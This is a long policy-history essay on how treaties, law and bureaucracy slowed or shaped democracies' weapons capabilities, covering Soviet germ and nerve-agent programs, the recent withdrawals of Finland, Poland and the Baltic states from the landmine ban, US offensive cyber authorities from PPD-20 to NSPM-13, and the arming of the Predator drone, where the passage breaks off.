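The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it while beginning a massive expansion of its own program, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) documents a 65-year effort, the largest of its kind, that involved 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff. Five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes took part, many of them posing as civilian laboratories or drug companies, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, but outsiders learned the full scale of the program only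 when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, stresses that the Soviet government expanded its biological weapons program at about the time the United States gave up its own. Part of the expansion came from disbelief that the Americans had stopped. From interviews with former Soviet weapons scientists, Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that officials appear to have raised anthrax output because they wrongly thought the United States was doing the same, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The Soviets did not follow the American example, partly because they could not verify that the United States had stopped or did not trust what they saw.

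Soviet chemists also began developing a new family of nerve agents, later known as Novichok, in the 1970s. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the program, helped expose it in 1992. The Soviets designed some of these agents for binary weapons, the type that Congress was then refusing to fund.

### Could the Soviets have used their lead?

One argument that the lead mattered is that NATO was vulnerable to gas. Wheeler told Nixon that if only one side had gas, the other would have to be ready for it everywhere along the front. Troops in protective suits move and fight more slowly, so an army that fears gas is at a disadvantage even if nobody uses it. Officials in the mid-1970s estimated that an adequate defense for US forces would cost $560 million to $720 million over eight years, and that units would still lose about 20 percent of their effectiveness. Avoiding most of that loss might cost $3 billion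 or more over 15 years. The allies had very little protection, and apart perhaps from France they could not quickly acquire chemical weapons of their own. If the American stockpile failed to deter a gas attack, NATO would have had to choose between a conventional reply that might be too weak and a nuclear one.

This was a real weakness, but moral objections explain only part of it. Nixon's order expressly allowed defensive work, and no one thought it wrong to buy gas masks and shelters. Even so, the United States spent an average of less than $30 million a year on developing and buying such equipment from 1969 to 1974, an amount the same officials called inadequate.

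Others doubted that the Soviets could have gained much from using gas or germs. Soviet planners usually seem to have expected to use chemical weapons in a war that was already nuclear, where gas would have added little. The Defense Department and the CIA, however, cited two sources who disagreed. Biological weapons were too slow for most battles, and while Moscow denied having them, violating the treaty gave it no power to deter, intimidate, or bargain.

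The Association of the United States Army argued that the Soviets would negotiate over chemical weapons only if the United States resumed production. The timing fits this argument, since production resumed in 1987 and the agreement followed in 1990. But Gorbachev was cutting many kinds of weapons in those years, including intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and the American binary weapons program was late and underused. The agreement also favored the United States, which had the smaller stockpile, so the Soviet lead seems to have gained Gorbachev little in the negotiations. Each country could keep at most 5,000 metric tons after 2002, so on the declared figures the Soviets had to destroy about 45,000 tons and the Americans about 20,000.

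### Getting rid of the old stockpile

Democratic constraints also slowed the United States when it tried to disarm. Congress had ordered the Defense Department to destroy the old stockpile by 30 September 1994. GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (1991) reported that the Army expected to finish in July 1999, at a cost of $6.5 billion, and that even this date would probably slip. It attributed the delays and costs to added requirements, rising wages and material prices, and technical and management problems.

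The Chemical Weapons Convention, which banned the weapons outright, took effect in 1997 and gave its members ten years to destroy their stocks. The United States missed the April 2007 deadline and an extended one in April 2012. It destroyed its last chemical munition in July 2023, in Kentucky.

Safety law shaped how the Army destroyed its chemical weapons. Congress barred the Army from moving them between states, so it needed a plant at each of eight mainland depots, with environmental permits from each state. The Army had planned to burn the whole stockpile, but people living near the depots feared toxic smoke. In 1996 Congress told the Defense Department to study alternatives, and the depots in Colorado and Kentucky eventually got plants that neutralized the agents with chemicals instead.

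The depots in Colorado and Kentucky held only about a tenth of the stockpile. The Army did not finish destroying the rest until January 2012, nearly five years after the first treaty deadline, so the dispute in those two states cannot explain why the United States missed that deadline. Engineering trouble, permits and the large number of plants are better explanations. The dispute helps to explain the 11 years that followed, but the new plants also had technical and funding problems, and incinerators would have taken years to build too.

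Russia inherited the Soviet stockpile, which was larger than the American one, and declared in September 2017 that it had destroyed all of it. The following March, someone used a Novichok agent to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

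## What did giving up landmines cost, and how fast can a state return to them?

In August 2025 Poland notified the United Nations that it was leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. In its notice, reproduced in the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), it warned that enemies might exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland, which also border Russia, left at about the same time. All five ended the ban on known dates and in peacetime, so their experience shows more clearly than the history of gas what happens when a democracy lifts a constraint.

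The Ottawa Convention, the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines, took effect in 1999. According to Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, members may not use, store, make or transfer mines that a victim sets off, for example by stepping on a pressure plate or pulling a tripwire. Members must destroy their stocks within four years. They may keep charges that a soldier fires by command, and mines designed for vehicles, which a person's weight does not trigger.

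The treaty had 166 members before the withdrawals. Nearly three dozen countries never joined, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines* (2026). They include the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan. Most democracies therefore gave up a weapon that Russia and China kept.

### American reversals

President Bill Clinton championed a ban early on but did not sign the treaty, because the armed forces wanted mines for the defense of South Korea. In 1998 he set a goal of joining by 2006 if the Defense Department could find and field suitable alternatives. George W. Bush dropped that goal in 2004. He promised that after 2010 the United States would give up "persistent" mines, which stay live for years, but he still allowed the use anywhere of "non-persistent" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time.

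Barack Obama restricted anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula in 2014 and ordered the destruction of stocks not needed there. Donald Trump lifted the geographic limit for non-persistent mines in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. On 2 December 2025 Hegseth rescinded Biden's policy. His memorandum lets regional US commanders decide where and when to use non-persistent mines.

These changes had little effect on what the forces did. Abramson reports that throughout the changes up to 2025, the United States made no new anti-personnel mines and used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. Officials put the stockpile at about three million mines in both 2014 and 2022, despite Obama's order. Commanders were allowed to use non-persistent mines in any country from 2004 to 2014 and again from 2020 to 2022, but they did not, so the policy was not what limited use.

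Commanders had other reasons not to use mines. In Iraq and Afghanistan they were fighting insurgents among civilians, where minefields are of limited use, and many of their allies belonged to the treaty. Public revulsion against mines may also have restrained them, but the dates of the policy changes are not enough to distinguish its effect from that of the military reasons.

Biden's decision in late 2024 to give Ukraine anti-personnel mines, as a "limited exception" to his own ban on transfers, had a more direct effect. American policy had kept the mines from Ukraine for more than two years of full-scale war, but they already existed, so nobody had to build a factory first. A country that had joined the treaty and destroyed its stock could not have made the same reversal.

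### How useful were the mines?

In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which was campaigning for a ban, published *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, a study of the mines' military value. Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier, examined 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which these mines had played a major part in deciding the outcome. The study also pointed out that a minefield takes a long time to lay properly and does little unless troops watch it and can fire on anyone who tries to clear it. But few weapons decide a war by themselves, and mines could still save a defending battalion without changing a war's outcome.

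The American case for keeping landmines rested on Korea, where a large North Korean army is a short distance from Seoul. Mines could slow its infantry while reinforcements arrived. But South Korea has never joined the treaty and could lay mines itself. Joint command was a harder problem, because an American general would lead both countries' forces in a war, and the treaty forbids members to help anyone do what it bans.

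In *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001), a US National Research Council committee expected some substitutes to be ready by Clinton's target date, but not replacements for every type of mine. It thought later technology might outperform the mines. The Army eventually fielded one substitute, Spider, which alerts a soldier who then decides whether to fire. Under a ban, an army that can afford such systems gives up only whatever advantages the mines have over their substitutes.

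The war in Ukraine has strengthened the case for mines. Delval and Rogers (2026), in *Legality and Reality*, conclude that it demonstrates their "continuing military utility". In 2023, Ukraine failed to break through Russian defenses in the Zaporizhzhia region that had about 1,500 mines per square kilometer, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland to resume anti-personnel mine production, plans border minefields* (2026). But those defenses also included anti-tank mines, trenches, artillery and drones. Anti-personnel mines make it dangerous for soldiers to lift anti-tank mines by hand, but it is hard to say how much they contributed to the Russian success.

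Estonia made a narrower argument when it explained its withdrawal to the other members. It said a ban that binds only the defender may not keep the attacker's mines off the defender's land, but may deprive the defender of a way to restrict the attacker's movements. Estonia's own military commander, Andrus Merilo, thought the country did not need to leave at that point, according to ERR News' *EDF commander*. He also disputed that simple mines are cheap, since someone eventually has to clear them.

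### How long the law took

The defense ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended withdrawal in March 2025, and Finland's government followed in April. A member must give six months' notice before leaving the treaty. The table shows how long the legal steps took in each country and what its government planned to do after withdrawing.

| Country | Parliament's vote | Notice to the UN | Exit took effect | Plans for anti-personnel mines |
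|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | April 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | No commitment to produce them (July 2025) |
| Lithuania | May 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Tens of thousands or more; talks to begin after exit |
| Estonia | 4 June 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | No immediate plans to buy (July 2025) |
| Finland | 19 June 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | One million; production by 2028 |
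| Poland | June 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | More than ten million under discussion (2026) |

The legal process took roughly seven to eight months from the vote, and most of that was the notice period. Lithuania had already gone through a similar process when it became the first country to leave the treaty against cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter smaller bomblets. Its parliament voted to leave in July 2024, and the exit took effect on 6 March 2025.

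### Finland's return to mines

In July 2025, officials said that Finland and Lithuania could start producing anti-personnel mines in 2026, once they had left the treaty (Sytas and Kauranen, *Finland and Lithuania set to produce anti-personnel mines, officials say*). Anti-mine campaigners replied that restarting production could be expensive and slow.

So far the campaigners have been right about how long a return would take. In October 2026 Colonel Riku Mikkonen, who oversees the Finnish army's engineer troops, said Finland had signed no contracts. Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026) reports that the army hopes to sign them by the end of 2027, for production to begin by 2028, and to receive the full order in the 2030s.

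Training was quicker to arrange. Finland announced it soon after the exit, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Finnish Defence Forces initiate anti-personnel landmine procurement and training*. Conscripts, reservists and serving soldiers were to learn how to mark and record minefields and where to place them to avoid harming civilians (Militarnyi, *Finland to Begin Purchasing and Manufacturing Anti-Personnel Mines in 2026*, 2026). They can practice with dummy mines, so training can begin before the factories produce live ones.

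If production starts in January 2028, it will start 33 months after the Finnish government announced its intention to leave. The legal process of leaving took about nine of those months, and procurement and industry account for the other 24. According to Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026), the army began preparing the purchase only when the exit took effect, so the legal process added to the total. The army could probably have done some of that work during the notice period. Lithuania's vice minister of defense said in July 2025 that her ministry was already doing preparatory work, as LRT reported in *After leaving Ottawa Convention, Lithuania eyes domestic landmine production* (2025).

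But counting only from April 2025 understates the treaty's effect on Finland. When Finland joined in 2012, it had more than a million anti-personnel mines, mostly made by its own armed forces to 1960s designs, and it destroyed them. Mikkonen says such mines can last more than 50 years in storage. Without the treaty, Finland would probably still have had a large usable stock when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, though some mines might have been near the end of their lives. Undoing the ban took nine months, but on the current schedule it will have left Finland without a full stock for about two decades.

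Other countries' laws also slow Finland's return to landmines, so some of the delay that looks industrial has a legal cause. Most of Finland's partners still belong to the treaty and cannot sell it mines. Only a few of the countries with which it has traded arms, such as the United States, South Korea and Israel, have long been outside the treaty. Darius Antanaitis, co-founder of the Lithuanian company Ostaralab, expects treaty members to refuse to supply even parts.

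### Comparing mines that were never banned

Anti-tank mines provide a rough comparison, because the treaty never restricted them. In February 2026 a Latvian state company and a German manufacturer agreed to set up an anti-tank mine factory in Latvia. It should open in 2028, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Memorandum of Understanding signed* (2026). Finland hopes to begin making anti-personnel mines the same year. The products and companies differ, but a new mine factory seems to take about two years even when the mine was never banned.

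Countries that want anti-tank mines, however, can buy them without waiting for a factory. Latvia signed a €7 million contract for mines from a plant in Spain in October 2025, according to BB.LV's *Latvia to Purchase Anti-Tank Mines Worth Millions of Euros* (2025). Lithuania had received anti-tank mines worth more than €3 million by June 2026, according to Lrytas' *Į Lietuvą pristatytos prieštankinės minos už daugiau kaip 3 mln. eurų* (2026). The ban on anti-personnel mines thus seems to cause lasting delay mainly through a shortage of sellers.

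Bureaucracy can also delay a weapon that nobody has banned. In December 2025 Lithuania signed a €22.8 million contract for anti-tank mines with Eksplosita, a company with one registered employee. The defense minister canceled it the next month, after press reports and questions from law enforcement about how officials had chosen the supplier (LRT's *Lithuanian MoD cancels mine contract amid doubts about transparency*).

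By July 2025, five months before its exit from the Ottawa Convention took effect, Lithuania already planned to spend €800 million on mines over ten years, including €500 million for anti-tank mines. Companies still hesitated to invest. Antanaitis said his firm would have to redesign its anti-tank mine to meet specifications that seemed to suit a Polish model, and might have to close the factory after filling the order. The vice minister denied that the ministry had written the specifications to suit a foreign product.

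### Poland, Estonia and Ukraine

Poland gave up much less than Finland by joining the treaty. It reported only 16,957 anti-personnel mines when it joined and had destroyed them by April 2016, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Poland*. It had also stopped making them long before the treaty bound it in 2013. *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit* (Erling, Florkiewicz and Charlish, 2026), published just before the exit, noted that new production would be the country's first since the Cold War. The treaty can therefore at most have kept Poland from restarting production earlier.

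The day before Poland left the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the country would soon be able to mine its eastern borders within 48 hours. He had just watched a demonstration of an unmanned vehicle that lays anti-tank mines, so his promise is weak evidence of how soon Poland will have anti-personnel mines.

After the exit, Poland was still consulting manufacturers about buying well over ten million anti-personnel mines. One of them was Belma, a state-owned company in Bydgoszcz. Its chief executive told GeekWeek (*Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony*) that Belma had increased its capacity for anti-tank weapons 35-fold and made its own components. That existing industry may let Poland move faster than Finland, but in late November 2026 Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) still described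 production in both countries as planned.

Estonia did not want any mines immediately when it left the treaty. Its defense minister, Hanno Pevkur, called them "an option in the back pocket". Estonian law still prohibited most transfers of anti-personnel mines after the exit. The Riigikogu's *The National Defence Committee initiated a Bill for allowing transfer of landmines* explains that a parliamentary committee proposed repealing that rule in 2026. The law would have caused a second legal delay if Estonia had needed mines urgently, but the country had none on order.

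Countries like Estonia have a reason to leave the treaty before a war starts, because if a country is at war when its six months' notice runs out, the withdrawal does not take effect until the war ends. Ukraine, a member, ran into this problem. In July 2025 it announced that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty, which has no provision for suspension, and the other members rejected the move that December. Ukraine had agreed to take American anti-personnel mines a year earlier, while still bound by the treaty, so the ban did not stop it from getting mines once a supplier was willing.

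### What supporters of the ban say

Supporters of the treaty object mainly to the harm mines do to civilians. The Red Cross counted more than 6,000 people killed or wounded in 2024 by mines and other explosives left behind by wars, nearly half of them children. That count includes unexploded shells and bombs, so it overstates the toll from anti-personnel mines alone. In *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades of humanitarian progress*, written for the British charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) warned that Finland's purchase would endanger civilians and weaken the treaty's protections.

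The five governments say they will keep the mines in storage in peacetime and mark any minefields they lay. Mikkonen says the army will know where its mines are and can clear them after a war. His argument is stronger for a prepared minefield on a country's own border than for mines that soldiers scatter during a battle. The defender's own citizens would be most at risk. Finland had many mine accidents in Lapland after the Second World War.

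The other argument is that withdrawals weaken the norm that a decent state does not use these weapons. Prince Mired of Jordan, the treaty's special envoy, warned that they could deprive the treaty of its "teeth", and Amnesty International's *The ghost of a century past. Anti-personnel mines are back in Europe* criticized the European Union for failing to condemn them. American behavior gives this argument some support, since the United States stopped making the mines and almost entirely stopped using them without joining the treaty. Russia's behavior is strong evidence against it, since Russia never joined and has mined Ukraine heavily.

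The norm's largest practical effect has probably been to leave few countries willing to sell mines. The withdrawals may reverse that. Polish officials and companies have discussed exports to Ukraine and to other NATO countries on Russia's border, and Latvia's defense minister has expressed interest in cooperating. Mikkonen thinks the Baltic states and Poland might want Finnish mines. If Finland and Poland build their factories, the next country to leave the treaty will be able to buy mines much sooner than Finland and Poland could.

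## Did legal review or unclear authority slow offensive cyber operations?

Breaking into foreign computers to disrupt or damage them does not require a factory or a willing seller, as acquiring landmines does, so industrial delay is less likely to hide the effect of rules. The United States also loosened its rules on such operations in August 2018, so their effect can be tested by comparing operations before and after that date.

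### Why hacking raises legal questions

The law of war forbids attacks on civilians and requires commanders to weigh expected civilian harm against military gain. That harm is harder to estimate for code that copies itself than for a bomb, because armies and civilians share networks and the code may reach machines its developers never considered. A cyberattack may also have to disable a server in a country outside the conflict, and lawyers disagree about when that violates the country's sovereignty.

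In American law, the requirements for an operation also depend on who runs it. The armed forces and the intelligence agencies act under separate parts of the US Code, with different approvals and congressional committees overseeing them. If the government hides its role in an operation abroad, the operation may count as covert action, which requires a written finding by the president and a report to Congress. The law exempts "traditional military activities", but for years officials were unsure whether hacking counted as one.

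Spies and soldiers also have conflicting uses for the same break-in, since an attack usually reveals it and ends the spying. Borghard and Lonergan say in *What Do the Trump Administration's Changes to PPD-20 Mean* that this conflict led to the 2009 decision to put one officer in charge of both Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

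*An Assessment of International Legal Issues in Information Operations* (1999), an early review by Pentagon lawyers, found no outright bar to the operations the Department of Defense was then considering, although it identified many legal uncertainties that careful planning could reduce. The lawyers did rule out some tricks, and Nextgov's *Pentagon labels computer morphing a war crime* (1999) reported their view that faking images of an armistice ceremony would be perfidy, a forbidden betrayal of the enemy's trust.

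Military doctrine was in a worse state than the law. According to the Hoover Institution's *US Cyber Command's First Decade*, the Defense Department had secretly foreseen "information warfare" by 1992, but in 1996 the Joint Chiefs of Staff grouped hacking under "information operations", a broad category that also included propaganda and electronic jamming.

### Iraq and Libya

In the summer of 2002, President George W. Bush signed a secret directive ordering a plan for cyberattacks. Route Fifty's *U.S. aims to make war on Iraq's networks* (2003) quoted an intelligence official who said that some attacks on Iraq had already begun. Before the 2003 invasion, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies also prepared a much more ambitious plan to freeze billions of dollars in Saddam Hussein's bank accounts and cripple his government's finances.

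Bush's officials did not carry out the plan, and American troops took Baghdad in about three weeks without it. The officials feared that the damage would spread through the Middle East to Europe and perhaps to the United States. "We had the tools," a senior official told Markoff and Shanker (2009), in *Halted '03 Iraq Plan Illustrates U.S. Fear of Cyberwar Risk*. If so, the technology was ready and fear of the consequences stopped its use. That fear was partly moral and partly self-interested, since American banks were also at risk. The same officials did approve attacks on Iraq's telephone networks, which briefly disrupted service in neighboring countries, so they were willing to accept some harm to bystanders.

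Unclear authority did not stop an attack in 2007 either. That May, at the request of the director of national intelligence, Bush approved an NSA operation in person. The NSA alone carried out the attack, which targeted the phones and computers that Iraqi insurgents were using to plan roadside bombings. Nextgov's *The cyberwar plan, not just a defensive game* (2009) reported that the operation helped US forces take over the insurgents' communications.

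The Libyan case of 2011 is harder to classify because unclear authority was only one of several reported reasons for holding back. Obama administration officials considered hacking Libya's military networks before the air campaign, to cut the links between its early-warning radars and its missile batteries. They never came "close to pulling the trigger", a defense official said in *US weighed cyber attack in Libya war* (2011). According to Vice's summary of a New York Times report, officials feared setting a precedent for China and Russia, doubted that there was time to scout the networks and write the code, and had not settled whether the president had the power to order such an attack.

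Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who had advised the Bush administration, was skeptical of some of these reasons. Goldsmith (2011), in *Quick Thoughts on the USG's Refusal to Use Cyberattacks in Libya*, questioned the worry about the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law that limits a president's power to fight without Congress, because the air strikes used instead of the hack raised the same issue more sharply. In the Brookings version of the essay, he added that others had already broken any taboo on cyberweapons, citing Russian attacks on Georgia and the Stuxnet sabotage program.

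Lack of time is the most convincing explanation. The Libyan uprising began in mid-February 2011 and the air strikes on 19 March, so planners had about a month to get into an unfamiliar network. Even with every legal doubt settled, they probably would not have had working code by then. They also had a good substitute in cruise missiles and aircraft, which quickly disabled most of the air defenses.

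### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds, probably destroying about 1,000, while operators saw normal readings. Neither the United States nor Israel has acknowledged involvement. David Sanger reported in the New York Times in June 2012 that the two countries had built Stuxnet together, that Bush had started the program in 2006 and that Obama had sped it up.

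By Sanger's account, the program took years because engineers had to map the plant's control systems and test the code on replicas of the centrifuges. Authority was clear, because presidents followed the operation closely and the intelligence agencies were used to secret work. Legal doubts therefore did not prevent the most ambitious cyberattack of the period, which was under way well before the Libyan debate.

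Stuxnet released its destructive part only if it found the specific equipment used at Natanz, and it stopped spreading after a set date in June 2012. Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser on cybersecurity, saw these restraints as a sign that Washington lawyers had influenced the design. Stuxnet still escaped from Natanz and reached about 100,000 computers, but it did little harm to them. The restraints may have lengthened development, but they also had a military use, because code that does nothing on most machines is harder to notice.

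### The rules of 2012

In October 2012 Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), a secret order that leaked the next year. The White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, as the directive is titled, required specific presidential approval for operations "reasonably likely to result in significant consequences", meaning loss of life, significant retaliation, significant property damage, serious harm to foreign policy or serious economic impact. Journalists often overstate this as a requirement that the president approve every operation outside American networks. Still, the clause on foreign policy could cover many attacks on foreign computers, so a cautious official would have had reason to send most proposals to the president.

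The directive also required the United States to get consent from any country where it expected to cause effects, or which hosted the American computers used in the operation. It allowed exceptions for military actions the president had approved, for self-defense, and for cases where the president judged the need great enough. In an emergency, the defense secretary could act defensively without waiting for the president's approval if significant consequences were unlikely.

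Little of this was strictly about ethics. The directive told agencies to follow the law of armed conflict and the "values, principles, and norms" that the United States promoted abroad, but its detailed provisions mostly protected American interests, such as alliances, intelligence sources and the economy. It also said that an attack could take considerable time and effort to prepare if the government did not already have access to the target, an obstacle that changing the rules would not remove.

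### Telling allies about Glowing Symphony

In 2016 Cyber Command prepared Operation Glowing Symphony to keep the Islamic State off the internet by locking its propagandists out of their accounts and deleting their files. Some of the files were on servers in countries outside the war zone, including allied ones. Ellen Nakashima reported in the Washington Post in May 2017 that officials had argued for weeks about whether to warn those governments. The Defense Department wanted to act without warning them, while officials at the State Department, the CIA and the FBI feared that secrecy would damage cooperation with allies. The government notified some of the countries and went ahead in late 2016.

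Declassified records confirm that the approval process caused some delay. The Defense Post's *US cyber war against ISIS faced bureaucratic hurdles, newly declassified documents reveal* reports that the National Security Council, the president's security staff, intervened and delayed the operation, and that permission to attack particular targets was hard to get in time. The question of allied consent was partly legal, but departments spent the weeks of delay arguing over foreign policy. A clearer rule about who decides could have shortened the argument without any change in the law.

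Those weeks came at the end of a much longer wait. American aircraft had been bombing the Islamic State since 2014, but Cyber Command was still building the force it needed. C4ISRNET's *What new documents reveal about Cyber Command's biggest operation* describes the difficulty of building that force while running operations. The command could not handle the terabytes of data it captured, according to records published by the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University. CyberScoop reported that the operation largely succeeded, although the command had difficulty vetting targets and the enemy nearly discovered it at least once.

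### What changed in August 2018

President Trump replaced PPD-20 in August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which is still classified. The Defense Department's general counsel described it as allowing the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *White House Releases Document Governing US Cyber Ops Policy*. Commanders could then act within set limits without taking each operation to the White House, though they still had to coordinate with other agencies.

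In the same month, the 2019 defense authorization act declared clandestine military operations in cyberspace a traditional military activity, which exempted them from the covert action rules. Major General Charles Moore, then Cyber Command's director of operations, told reporters that without this clause the military would essentially have had to acknowledge its operations openly. The change also let the command work outside its own networks before the 2018 midterm elections. Major General Timothy Haugh said his force could previously operate only on the Defense Department's network.

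A senior defense official quoted by C4ISRNET (2019) claimed that he could count the operations of the previous eight to ten years "on less than two fingers". He said there had been many more in the months since August but refused to give a number. His count is hard to reconcile with the known history unless it leaves out operations by intelligence agencies, and he had an interest in praising the new process. Even so, such a quick increase suggests that the old rules had been holding back operations the force could already carry out.

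WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded 'operational success,' Federal CISO says* also reports a White House official's view that the new approval process was much quicker than the old one. Outsiders cannot check this because the government has not released the memorandum or approval times. Congress waited about 17 months to see the memorandum. Representative Jim Langevin, who had pressed for access, then told MeriTalk he was more confident that it contained the necessary checks.

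Judging by what ended the delay, its cause was mostly bureaucratic. The president ended much of it by delegating his own authority, which required no legislation. The covert action statute caused the legal part of the delay, which Congress removed by clarifying a definition. International law cannot have been the main obstacle, because the law of war and the rules on sovereignty were the same in September 2018 as in July.

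### Counting operations since then

Cyber Command has grown busier. Its "hunt forward" missions, in which allies invite American teams to search their networks for foreign hackers, rose from about five in 2018 to about 25 in 2024, according to MeriTalk (2024). Defense Daily's *Cyber Command Increasing Operations, Acting Commander Says* (2025) put the total for 2024 at more than 6,000 successful operations, up by roughly a quarter. Nextgov/FCW's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026) reported another rise of 25 percent.

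These totals include defensive work, and the command has not broken them down. An official who counted fewer than two operations in a decade and a general who counted 8,000 in a year were clearly counting different things, so the ratio of their figures does not measure the effect of the 2018 rules. The recent growth is more informative. Operations rose 25 percent a year for two years, or about 56 percent between 2023 and 2025, with NSPM-13 in force throughout. Because the approval rules did not change, the increase must have come from more people, more experience or more willing leaders.

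The rules may change again. The Biden administration reviewed NSPM-13, and Representative Mike Gallagher warned in a statement carried by WisPolitics that more review by other agencies would slow the military. In December 2025, Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* reported that Trump's officials planned to re-examine NSPM-13, apparently to allow more offensive action.

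In August 2026 Trump signed another memorandum, which lets vetted companies carry out operations against foreign criminal groups under government direction. Speed was evidently not its only aim, since program directors must approve every operation and each company must post a $1 million bond (Wiley, *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime*, 2026). In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, Bailey (2026) expects large companies to stay away because the legal and operational risks are ill-defined. If he is right, legal uncertainty will delay the program even though the president wants it.

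### The shortage of people and tools

The Defense Department began building 133 cyber teams in 2013. All of them could do some work by October 2016, but they reached full strength only in May 2018, three months before the rules changed. Also in May 2018, the military raised Cyber Command to the same rank as its other major commands. Any of these changes could have increased the number of operations, and a 2019 C4ISRNET report attributed the increase to the new authorities, a maturing command and a more experienced force.

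Max Smeets, a political scientist, explains in *No Shortcuts* (2022) why states struggle to build military cyber forces. He argues that they need people, exploits (ways of using software flaws), tools, infrastructure and organization. He considers people the most important, including analysts, linguists, lawyers and administrators as well as hackers. Buying a stock of secret software flaws does not make up for a lack of these people. Dozens of governments have announced military cyber commands, but few are known to have done much with them.

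Cyberweapons are also hard to stockpile. A bomber can strike many interchangeable targets, as Borghard and Lonergan point out, but a tool for disabling a power plant or an air defense system usually needs its own access and custom code. If the target's owners replace the equipment or fix the flaw, which they may do at any time, the attackers have to start again. Governments that face no legal limits still have this problem.

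Capacity now seems to be the main limit on offensive cyber operations. In September 2026, eight years after the rules changed, Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's top civilian official for cyber policy, said of requests for cyber operations that "the demand far exceeds the supply we have" (Otto 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). Before 2018, approval was probably the main limit for some operations, especially those that needed little preparation. Even then, access and skilled people probably mattered more for attacks on well-defended or unfamiliar targets.

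### What less restraint produced in 2017

On 27 June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, malware disguised as ransomware that permanently destroyed data. The attackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread automatically, partly using a stolen NSA exploit. It paralyzed Ukrainian banks, ministries and transport. It also hit companies around the world, including the drug maker Merck and the shipping line Maersk, which had to reinstall about 45,000 computers. Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company, also reported an attack. A White House estimate put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

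This was the kind of spillover that Bush's officials had feared in 2003. Stuxnet also spread far beyond its target, but its designers had limited what it could do on other machines, while NotPetya destroyed data on almost any vulnerable machine it reached. Building in such limits takes extra work, so an attacker who skips them can probably move faster and hit more targets.

Russia gained little of military value from the damage. The front line in eastern Ukraine barely moved, and the attack gave Ukraine and its allies good reason to strengthen their defenses. But the consequences for Russia were also limited. The United States and Britain publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018, the United States imposed sanctions the next month, and American prosecutors charged six Russian officers in 2020. The officers remained out of reach of American courts, so a government that cares little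 about foreign bystanders might reasonably conclude that the consequences of such an attack are tolerable.

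## Why did some democracies arm drones years before others?

Armed drones are better documented in public records than cyber operations, and they allow a comparison among democracies with broadly similar laws and access to the technology. The United States first fired a missile from a drone in combat in October 2001, Britain in 2008 and France in 2019. Germany's defense minister wanted to choose an armed drone in 2013, but parliament was still approving purchases to arm the country's large drones in November 2026.

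### Arming the Predator

The Predator drone first flew in 1994 and initially carried only cameras. In 1996 the House of Representatives approved $10 million for a trial of armed drones, but the Defense Department opposed the idea and Congress dropped it. *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle 2011), an almost day-by-day account of the project, gives no reason for this opposition. During NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, an Air Force unit called Big Safari took less than three weeks to fit a Predator with a laser for marking targets and fly it. After the war the Air Force removed the lasers because they were not an official requirement.

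The decision in 1996 may have caused a four-year delay, longer than any later obstacle did. But the Predator was also unreliable, and in June 2000 an Air Force colonel who had studied drones still doubted its long-term future.

On 21 June 2000, General John Jumper, head of the Air Force's combat command, ordered the Big Safari unit to arm the Predator. The unit chose the Hellfire, an Army anti-tank missile that was light and already in mass production. The president of the company that made the Predator told Jumper he could do the job in two months for $2 million, and Jumper found $3 million.

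Two legal requirements then interrupted the work. One was that the Air Force needed approval from congressional leaders to spend money on a new project. Its lawyers stopped all work for ten days before the approval came on 21 September. This rule protects Congress's control of spending and has nothing to do with the ethics of weapons.

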